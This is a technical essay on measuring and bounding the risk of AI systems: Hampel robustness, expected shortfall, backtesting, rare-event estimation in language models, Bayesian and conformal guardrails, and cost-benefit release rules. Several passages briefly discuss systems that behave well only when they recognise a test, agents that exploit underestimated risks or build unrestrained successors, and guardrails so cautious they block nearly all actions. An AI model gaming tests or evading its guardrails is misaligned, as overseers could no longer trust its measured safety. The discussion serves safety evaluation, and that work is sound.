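Frank Hampel gave the standard definition of this kind of robustness in 1971. An estimate is *Hampel robust* if a small enough change in the distribution behind the data has only a small effect on the distribution of the estimates, for all large samples. Moving 0.1% of the probability counts as a small change, even if it moves to an enormous loss. After such a move, the 99% quantile still lies between the original 98.9% and 99.1% quantiles, which are usually close together. But the same move can raise ES, or even the expected loss, by any amount.

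VaR loses this advantage when the probability of a yes-or-no harm is close to the threshold. If that probability is exactly 1%, the 99% quantile is not unique, and a slight change in the data can switch the estimate from zero to the full size of the harm. ES is steadier for a single harm of known size, because changing the probability by 0.1 percentage points changes the 99% ES by at most a tenth of that size. ES is fragile only when losses have no known maximum.

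Robustness also depends on the method of estimation. If an evaluator fits a normal distribution to the data, the estimates of VaR and ES are both based on the standard deviation. The effect of one extreme result then grows with its square, so even VaR is no longer robust.

### The conflict with subadditivity

VaR and ES belong to a family of risk measures that are weighted averages of the loss's quantiles. As with the rank-based rules for combining evaluators, such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease as the quantiles get worse. Cont and colleagues show that its usual estimate is robust only if the most extreme quantiles have zero weight. Weights that met both conditions would all be zero, so no measure in this family has both properties.

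One of their alternatives averages the quantiles over a range that stops short of the extreme, such as 99% to 99.9999%. With far fewer than a million trials, the result is almost the same as ES. This measure is robust, but it ignores the worst one in a million cases. *Median shortfall*, which He and colleagues prefer, is the median of the tail instead of its average. At the 99% level, it is the 99.5% VaR. In the example with two kinds of incident, it is ten deaths, however many people the severe incident kills.

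Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, think Hampel's definition is the wrong test for risk. Two distributions can be close by his standard and have completely different tails, so a robust measure has to be nearly blind to the tail. They also consider the division into robust and non-robust measures artificial. Their version uses a distance that takes account of large losses, raised to some power $p$. A measure that is robust only with a high $p$ is more fragile, and its *index of robustness* is one divided by the lowest $p$ that works:

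| Risk measure | Index of robustness |
|---|---|
| VaR | Infinite |
| Expected loss and ES | 1 |
| Measure based on the expected square of the loss, as in the Dutch nuclear rule | 1/2 |
| Entropic risk measure | 0 |

Föllmer and Weber explain that no convex risk measure that depends only on the loss distribution can have a robustness index above 1, so ES is as robust as such a measure can be. A regulator who counts large accidents more than proportionally to their size, as the Dutch rule does, has to accept less robust estimates.

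### Scoring past forecasts

A regulator can also check evaluators' past estimates against what happened, which bankers call *backtesting*. One method gives each forecast $x$ a score $S(x, y)$ once the outcome $y$ is known, where lower is better, and averages the scores. The test is fair only if an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. A quantity is *elicitable* if a score with this property exists.

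The mean is elicitable, with the squared error $(x-y)^2$ as its score. So is VaR, with the score

$$S(x,y) = u\max(y-x,\,0) + (1-u)\max(x-y,\,0).$$

At the 99% level, each death above the forecast adds 99 times as much to the score as each death below it. The expected score is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast 1% of the time.

The probability of a harm is the mean of a loss that is either 0 or 1, so a regulator can compare the three evaluators by their squared errors. But on a short record, a less accurate evaluator can score better. The first evaluator's 0.1% scores better than the third's 2% whenever the harm occurs in fewer than 1.05% of cases, the midpoint between them. Suppose the true probability is 2% and the regulator has records for twenty comparable systems. There is a 67% chance that none of them caused the harm, in which case the first evaluator scores better than the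 third even though its estimate is too low by a factor of twenty.

ES is not elicitable, as the earlier example shows. Two distributions each have a 97.5% ES of 10, but their equal mixture has an ES of 12.5. If a score made 10 the best forecast under each distribution, it would also make 10 the best forecast under the mixture, because the expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under the two distributions. But the mixture's ES is 12.5, so no score can make the true ES the best forecast in all three cases.

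A regulator who wants a measure that is both coherent and elicitable can use an *expectile*, which is the number $e$ that satisfies

$$k\,E[\max(X-e,\,0)] = E[\max(e-X,\,0)]$$

for some chosen $k \ge 1$. With $k = 1$, this is the expected loss. With $k = 99$, it is about 90 deaths in the example with two kinds of incident. The score is the squared error, multiplied by $k$ if the loss exceeds the forecast. Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild conditions, expectiles are the only elicitable coherent measures that depend just on the loss distribution. Their index of robustness is 1, the same as that of ES. The drawback is that $k$ is harder to explain to the public than "the average of the worst 1% of cases".

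It is also possible to score ES together with VaR, as Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016. If an evaluator forecasts a VaR of $v$ and a positive ES of $e$, one suitable score is

$$S(v,e,y) = \log e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{1-u}\right).$$

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula implies that the expected value of the bracket is lowest when $v$ is the true VaR, and that this minimum is the true ES. With that $v$, the expected score is $\log e + \mathrm{ES}/e$, which is lowest when $e$ is the true ES. A regulator who checks ES forecasts this way must therefore also collect VaR forecasts.

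Financial regulators use different risk measures. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists VaR for the EU's insurance rules, ES for Switzerland's, and both for the Basel banking rules.

### Three million clean trials

For a catastrophe, evaluators hope never to have any outcomes to score except "no harm". With $n$ independent harmless trials instead of the earlier 300, the 95% upper bound solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$:

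$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years to demonstrate the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour this way.

The problem gets harder as the number of uses grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each will produce one harmful output a day on average. If any single query could cause a severe harm, and the limit on the probability of such a harm is 1% a year, the permitted probability per query is about 1% divided by the number of queries in the year. By the $3/n$ rule, the evaluator needs 300 clean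 test queries for every query the system will answer that year.

Even this calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. All three assumptions can be false for AI tests.

Three million trials might consist of 3,000 prompts with 1,000 responses to each. If the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, this is little better than 3,000 trials, and the upper bound is 0.1% instead of one in a million. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change the outcome. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

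The test prompts may also leave out the most dangerous users. If one query in 10,000 comes from a skilled attacker who succeeds 5% of the time, the overall chance of harm per query is five in a million. Tests without such attackers will miss this risk, however many trials they include. Real attackers can also change their methods after release.

If a system can recognise a test and behave well in it, extra trials only tighten the bound on its behaviour *under test*. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader misses half of the harmful outputs, the upper bound doubles to about $6/n$.

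### When a few cases dominate the average

A loss has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a given level falls slowly as the level rises. A standard example is

$$P(X > x) = x^{-a} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1,$$

where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. If $a$ is above 1, ES is $a/(a-1)$ times VaR. That is 1.5 times VaR for $a = 3$ and 11 times for $a = 1.1$. In the second case, about 43% of the 99% ES comes from the worst one in a million cases, compared with 0.2% in the first. An evaluator with 1,000 trials has only a 0.1% chance of seeing even one of those cases, and will probably underestimate ES badly.

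If $a$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and so is ES. The estimate from any sample is still finite, but it tends to keep growing as the evaluator adds trials. Harm to people has a maximum because the world's population is finite, but ES may then depend mainly on that maximum. With $a = 1/2$, the 99% ES is 190,000 deaths if the loss cannot exceed a million, and about 18 million if it cannot exceed eight billion. An evaluator whose tests produce only small losses cannot distinguish these cases. Cont and colleagues also cite work showing that combining risks with very heavy tails can increase the danger, which makes subadditivity an unnatural requirement for such risks.

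It is also difficult to measure how heavy a tail is. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested four open language models on 30,000 prompts each and used a classifier to score the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1. Zhou then estimated the *tail index*, which is $1/a$ in the example above. A simple fit gave values of about 0.9 to 1.2. A value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The fit failed because scores were bunched near the maximum. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a maximum, the tail index was between about −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail.

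In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the tail index by 0.28, but the difference fell to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model, because only the top 5% of scores enter the estimate.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Evaluators can sometimes do better than the $3/n$ bound by recording more than whether each trial passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not produced one yet. They generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that a model would respond to each query with a specific harmful answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities,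 on a scale suggested by extreme value theory, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful for spotting problems early, but a factor of ten is a wide margin near a threshold, since the true value behind a forecast of 0.5% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution.

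Angell and colleagues directly estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models and collected 10,000 responses to each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Researchers can use *importance sampling* to avoid collecting so many responses. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and those answers have an average weight of 1/2,000, the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer is one in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and about 500 are enough for a probability of around one in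 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, and direct sampling cannot confirm its smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours from a model's responses alone. At each stage, their method keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates similar ones. The final probability is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, so six stages that each keep the worst tenth would reach one in a million. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. They studied extremely long answers and, for the open models only, endless repetition, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

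The prompts come from an artificial distribution that Eshra and colleagues build from another model's representation of words. The results allow a fair comparison between models but do not estimate how often a behaviour would occur in real use, and they vary substantially with the choice of distribution. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" uses more realistic prompts but, as Eshra and colleagues point out, cannot precisely measure sufficiently rare events. *SHARP* (2026), which compares language models by their 95% ES, has a related limitation because its "worst 5%" refers to the prompts in its own test set.

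These methods measure a model's outputs, but a risk threshold limits the harm those outputs lead to. Testing more prompts cannot show what people will do with a harmful answer, so the regulator has to rely on evaluators' judgement for that part of the loss.

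## Can a worst-case rule guarantee that real harm stays under the limit?

A worst-case expectation bounds the real risk on one condition. If the true distribution $P^*$ belongs to the set of priors $\mathcal{Q}$, then

$$E_{P^*}[X] \le \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[X],$$

because the true expected loss is one of the numbers over which we take the maximum. A system whose worst case meets the limit therefore meets it in reality too. The hard part is knowing that $P^*$ is in the set.

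For a yes-or-no harm, a slightly weaker condition is enough. At least one distribution in the set must give the harm a probability no lower than the true one. If the true risk is 1.4%, the three evaluators' highest estimate of 2% is a valid bound, even though none of them is right. The bound fails if the true risk is 3%, and nobody could tell this from the three estimates.

A regulator can try to establish the condition instead of assuming it. It can start with many theories of how the world works and use data to rule out the wrong ones, while keeping the chance of ruling out the right one small.

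### A committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The paper imagines a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. The others could outvote that member, but if the committee acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the true probability.

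Some theories are more credible than others, so the guardrail uses each theory's *posterior* weight, which is its probability after Bayesian updating on the data. Let $\pi_i$ be the posterior weight of theory $i$, and let $h_i$ be the probability, under that theory, that the proposed action causes harm.

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory $c$ with the largest product $\pi_i h_i$, which has to be both plausible and alarming, and uses $h_c$ as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on, with a star marking the true theory,

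$$\pi_* h_* \le \pi_c h_c \le \pi_* h_c,$$

so $h_* \le h_c$, and the estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

Before then, the estimate can be too low. Suppose one theory has 90% of the weight and puts the risk at 0.5%, while another has 10% of the weight and puts it at 2%. Multiplying weight by risk gives 0.45% for the first theory and 0.2% for the second, so the guardrail uses the first theory's estimate of 0.5%. If the second theory is true, the real risk is four times that estimate. The proof does not establish when such underestimates will stop.

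When harms are rare, it can take many trials for the evidence to favour the true theory over a rival. Each observation raises the logarithm of $\pi_*/\pi_i$ on average by the relative entropy of the true theory with respect to theory $i$. If the true chance of harm per trial is 2% and the chance under a rival theory is 0.1%, the evidence takes about 170 trials to outweigh a prior that favours the rival by a thousand to one. If the chances are instead 20 in a million and one in a million, it takes about 170,000 trials.

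An agent that learns as it acts also changes the data it will see, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest $h_i$ among the theories it keeps. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

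$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior weight of the true theory}),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the set, so the estimate is never below the true risk.

The proof treats the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight like a share price. Under the true theory, this price never rises on average, whatever the data depend on. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling it if it did, which is impossible. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior weight, which is always enough to pass the test for staying in the set.

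We can apply this to the three evaluators by treating their estimates as theories and updating equal weights on them, as before. For $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 1.67%, so take 1.6%:

| Comparable systems that ran for a year without the harm | Weight of the 2% theory | Average risk | Highest risk in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.87% | 2% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 0.40% | 2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

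The 2% theory stays in the set until the record would be very surprising if that theory were true. If the third evaluator were right, the chance of seeing 200 harmless systems in a row would be only about 1.8%. A plain maximum always uses the most worried evaluator's estimate, but this rule eventually drops that estimate if the record is good enough.

But if the true risk is 5%, none of the three theories is correct. As data accumulates, the posterior will settle on 2%, the closest of the three figures, and the bound will stay too low permanently. The guarantee also requires $\alpha$ to be small compared with the prior weight of the correct theory, which nobody can identify. Splitting the weight equally among the three theories makes this requirement easy to satisfy, but it assumes that one of them is correct.

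A limit on the total chance of harm requires smaller values of $\delta$ and $C$ than these. If a system takes $n$ actions, and the guardrail blocks any with an estimated risk above $C$, the chance of harm is at most $\delta + nC$. For a 1% limit, $\delta = 5\%$ is therefore too large whatever the value of $C$. With $\delta = 0.5\%$, $C$ could be no more than five in a million for a system that takes 1,000 actions, and the 2% theory would stay in the set until about 320 systems had run without harm.

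### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the average reward. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and updates the weights after every reward.

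If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends. The level is about what the best arm typically pays on average, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each of four guardrails, which block any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a cutoff $C$:

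| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's probability | Almost no deaths at low cutoffs, many at a cutoff of 10% |
| Averaging | The average over all theories, weighted by the posterior | No deaths at low cutoffs, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Bound for independent data | The theory with the largest $\pi_i h_i$ | Very conservative, though its assumptions do not hold here |
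| Bound for changing data | The highest figure in the set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

The last guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to one, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes fewer.

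The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta/1{,}024$. For $\delta = 5\%$, that is about one in 20,000. Even for $\delta = 100\%$, which would guarantee nothing, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.1%. The guarantee therefore holds only for values of $\alpha$ at which the guardrail blocks nearly everything, which excludes the middling values that gave a reasonable balance. The test was also favourable, because the true theory was on the list by construction and the list was short enough to check in full.

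For large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but these overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, its estimate was usually too low. An evaluator checking a cautious rule should therefore look at its errors on the most dangerous cases rather than count how often it overestimates risk.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the excess caution. No matter how much data a guardrail has, some simple theory may fit all of it and still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that some error is unavoidable, because no algorithmic guardrail can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some that lack it. The posterior is also too hard to compute exactly for realistic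 systems. A neural network could approximate it, but an agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest, among other remedies for excess caution, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed an idealised agent with such a mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent is "95% pessimistic".

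An agent this pessimistic would explore too little to learn much, so it can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human operator or an older policy known to be safe. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case, and it always defers when that worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove two guarantees, the first of which is about performance. In the long run, the agent's plans do at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one.

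The second guarantee concerns safety. For any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if $\beta$ is close enough to one. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even be able to recognise it.

An altered copy of the true world-model could match its predictions until the event happens and then predict zero reward forever. No data from before the event can favor the true model over the copy, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The protection comes from a hypothesis that evidence cannot refute, the same kind that stops an agent with a vacuous set of priors from learning anything.

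The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The guarantee fails with probability at most $1-\beta$ divided by the doctored copy's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act first would help the agent recognise the true model, but the copy's weight would still be only a fixed fraction of that model's weight.

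This guarantee also needs the true model to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter point out that the list could include every model a computer could simulate, which makes the assumption easy to accept. But the weights must add up to one, so a longer list leaves less weight for the true model. A common scheme halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A model that takes 100 bits then gets a weight of about $10^{-30}$, so $\beta$ has to be correspondingly close to one, and $\alpha$ in the guardrail correspondingly close to zero. Lengthening the list to make it more credible that it contains the true model therefore makes the rule more conservative.

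The protection covers only new events, so it doesn't prevent the agent from repeating a harm that has already happened. The agent also avoids beneficial new events unless the mentor causes them first, and the mentor must be safe.

Later work on both lines replaces the worst case with a single prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives the agent a prior that allows rewards as low as $-L$, although the true rewards are between 0 and 1. After a run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to $-1$. If it gives probability $p$ to a permanent reward of $-L$, its expected reward is at most $1 - (L+1)p$, so it hands over control once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, or about 0.2% for $L = 1{,}000$.

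This agent maximises an ordinary expectation, and its caution comes entirely from the size of the possible loss. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent learns, which the earlier work did not. It does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The safety guarantee requires $L$ to double with each extra bit needed to describe the event to be avoided. The agent is not computable, and it might build a successor without this restraint.

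*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also relies on one posterior. The proposed system would learn to approximate it and would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. The paper bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that dangerously underestimates harm, assuming such predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them. But it measures harm by the posterior, not by the true distribution, and leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Whether the guarantee covers real harm therefore depends on the prior and the data, much as a worst-case rule's guarantee depends on the true distribution being in the set.

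Other researchers try to remove the assumptions one at a time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps the mentor but assumes no prior knowledge of the environment. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor as well. Its agent starts with a policy that works in familiar conditions and abstains when its inputs look unfamiliar.

### Guarantees from past cases

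Methods such as *conformal risk control* need neither a prior nor a list of theories. Conformal risk control uses labelled past cases to set a cutoff that keeps average harm within a chosen limit. It requires the past cases and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply this to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed step a risk score from 0 to 1. Steps with scores up to a cutoff $\tau$ run automatically. A second model reviews the others and may abort them, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider. To set the cutoff, Feng and colleagues take $n$ labelled steps, count the harmful ones with scores of at most $\tau$, and call this number $k(\tau)$. They choose the largest $\tau$ for which

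$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le b,$$

where $b$ is the budget. With 1,075 labelled steps and a budget of 5%, the cutoff may let through up to 52 harmful ones.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next step is harmful and gets through. If we also knew that step's label, we could pick a cutoff, at least as high as the actual one, that kept the share of all $n+1$ steps that are harmful and get through within $b$. Each of those steps is equally likely to be the new one, so at that cutoff the new step's chance of being harmful and getting through is at most $b$. Lowering the cutoff never lets more steps through, so the chance at the actual cutoff is also at most $b$.

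Even if no harmful step gets through, the method cannot certify a budget below $1/(n+1)$, which is the same bound that a near-ignorance set gives with $s = 1$.

Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as keeping harmful steps to 1% of those that run automatically, but their formula limits the harmful steps that run to 1% of all *proposed* steps. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps and the Guardian lets 20 through, 10 of them harmful, the method stays within the 1% budget even though half of the steps that ran did harm. The method also classes each step only as harmful or harmless, so a message to the wrong person counts as much as an emptied bank account.

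In one test with a 5% budget, 2.4% of proposed steps were harmful and ran, and about 90% of all steps ran automatically. In another test, which compared ways of handling rejected steps, 5.7% of proposed steps were harmful and ran at the calibrated cutoff, which exceeded the budget. More steps ran in that test, so the second model probably released some that the Guardian had stopped. The guarantee covers only the steps that pass the cutoff.

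Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent because steps within one task depend on each other, apps change, and attackers look for screens that the Guardian misjudges. Feng and colleagues keep each task whole when they divide their data, and they give more weight to apps that are common in actual use, but they do not claim that this restores the original guarantee. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a method for models that keep learning during use, where exchangeability fails by design. In 20 runs with a medical language model, the running risk never crossed its limit, but the limits were 20% to 30%.

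As with prediction sets, an average guarantee can hold even when failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of an agent's commands, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Fields that determine where something goes make up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% violation budget across all fields permits violations in up to about 8% of these destination fields. In one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall budget had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attack on a recipient or similar target.

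They therefore set a separate cutoff for each type of field. This works for recipients, but the guarantees are again weakest for the rarest and most sensitive fields. Credentials such as passwords are so rare in the data that their smallest certifiable budget averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, bound the quantity that conformal control leaves out, the average loss among the actions that actually run. Their loss is between 0 and 1 and takes account of severity. If $m$ of the calibration records are below a cutoff, and the analyst compares $K$ cutoffs fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every cutoff that satisfies

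$$\text{average observed loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}} \le \varepsilon$$

has a true average loss of at most $\varepsilon$. This *selective risk* guarantee holds for the whole calibrated rule with high probability, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. It needs independent records from the distribution the agent will meet in use, so Zhang and colleagues take only one record from each task.

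The guarantee requires a large margin. In their simulation, the rule could not certify any limit below about 1.4% with 40,000 records, although the true average loss was below 0.5%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, $m$, so halving it takes four times as many records. With their settings, reducing it to one in a million would take about 2.6 trillion records, compared with three million clean trials under the $3/n$ rule. Much of the difference arises because this inequality does not account for losses being rare.

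In the same simulation, choosing safeguards by both the probability and the severity of an error, rather than by probability alone, reduced the share of tasks with a severe side effect from 14.8% to 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works, and they state that their method does not guarantee safety.

One way to control harm over a whole task is to add up the estimated loss of each action and stop automatic execution when the total reaches a budget. The expected total stays within the budget if every estimate is at least as high as the true expected loss. In a test of this method, however, the estimates were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly, and the realised harm exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10%. Calibrated estimates are right on average, so many individual estimates will be too low. To make the budget reliable, each action would have to count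 at its worst-case expected loss over a set of possibilities that includes the true one.

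## What does caution cost when withholding a system also carries risk?

The most cautious guardrail in the bandit experiment rarely let the agent die, but it also blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. A regulator who withholds a useful AI system also gives up its benefits. If the system would have saved lives, a strict limit can lead to more deaths than it prevents.

### A limit derived from costs and benefits

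Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit $B$ and, with probability $p$, also causes a harm of size $L$ in the same unit. On average, releasing it is worth $B - pL$. If withholding it is worth zero, the regulator should release it when

$$p < \frac{B}{L}.$$

Gans (2024) starts from the same comparison in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Manski (2022) derives a more general version in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, for a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively. The doctor should treat once the probability of illness exceeds $C/(C+G)$, where $C$ is the loss from treating a healthy patient and $G$ is the gain from treating a sick one. Withholding an AI system corresponds to treating aggressively. Withholding a safe system loses $B$ and withholding a dangerous one gains $L - B$, so the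 threshold is again $B/L$.

A 1% limit therefore makes sense if the harm is 100 times as large as the benefit. If the harm is 1,000 deaths, a regulator who applies the limit is acting as if the release would save ten lives. One limit doesn't suit every system, because for the same harm, the limit should be 5% for a system that would save fifty lives and 0.1% for one that would save a single life.

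The ratio $B/L$ includes no margin for doubt about $p$. A regulator who lowers the limit because risk estimates are unreliable, and then compares the highest estimate with the lowered limit, counts the same doubt twice.

### Which figure should the regulator compare with the limit?

In the running example, the evaluators' estimates of the probability of harm range from 0.1% to 2%. If the harm would kill 1,000 people and the system's benefits would save ten, releasing it saves a net nine lives on average at the low end of the range and loses a net ten at the high end.

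Maxmin expected utility looks only at the high end, so it rejects the system. *Minimax regret* instead considers how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice for someone who knew $p$. Releasing the system could be worse by ten lives, and withholding it could be worse by nine, so the rule narrowly favours withholding. In general, if $p$ lies between $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$, and $B/L$ is between them, the rule favours release when

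$$p_{\text{high}}L - B < B - p_{\text{low}}L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p_{\text{low}} + p_{\text{high}}}{2} < \frac{B}{L}.$$

The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, puts a weight $\eta$ on the worst case and $1-\eta$ on the best.

| Rule | Figure to compare with $B/L$ | Running example | Release under a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | High end | 2% | No |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint | 1.05% | No, narrowly |
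| Hurwicz | $\eta\,p_{\text{high}} + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{low}}$ | $0.1\% + 1.9\%\,\eta$ | Only if $\eta$ is below about 0.47 |
| Plain average | Mean of the three estimates | 0.87% | Yes |

The midpoint exceeds the limit while the average does not because the midpoint leaves out the second evaluator's estimate of 0.5%, which is much closer to the low end. The midpoint is also sensitive to a single optimistic estimate. If the first evaluator had said zero, it would have been exactly 1%. But minimax regret does not relax the standard much when harms are rare. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the midpoint is at least half the high end, and under a 1% limit the rule never approves a system with an upper probability above 2%.

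Maxmin and minimax regret differ more when the regulator must choose a testing rule before seeing any results. Suppose that $p$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the regulator considers a rule of releasing the system only if 300 independent trials, each with the same chance of harm as the release, are all harmless. This rule does worst when $p$ is about 1.3%. Such a system has about a 2% chance of passing, and releasing it would lose about three lives on balance, so the expected loss is about 0.06 lives. Never releasing has an expected loss of zero by this measure, so a regulator using maxmin would never release the system, whatever the trials show. A regulator using minimax regret would choose the test, because never releasing could forgo ten lives, while the test's largest expected regret is about 4.2 lives, from rejecting fairly safe systems.

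Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must decide whether to adopt a new policy using evidence that could never fully settle whether it works, such as trial results from other countries. They prove that, under broad conditions, keeping the old policy regardless of the data is optimal under maxmin. Minimax regret can instead fail to determine the choice. When the evidence leaves a wide enough range of possible effects, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and two of them can recommend different actions on the same data.

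Minimax regret can also favour a partial release. If the range of net benefits is known, the best share of users to give access in the example is $9/(9+10)$, or about 47%. The largest regret is then about 4.7 lives, compared with nine for withholding the system. But this calculation assumes that benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the number of users. If a single attacker with access could cause all the harm, a release to 47% of users might carry nearly all the risk for less than half the benefit.

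### Two uncertain options

So far, we have assumed that withholding the system has a known value of zero. Suppose instead that hospitals would use it to catch dangerous drug combinations, and that delaying release by a year would lead to between 2 and 30 deaths. Releasing it would lead to between 1 and 20 expected deaths, based on the evaluators' range of probabilities for a harm that kills 1,000 people. Any pair of values from these two ranges is plausible.

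| Comparison | Worst case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each option on its own | 20 deaths if released, 30 if withheld | Release |
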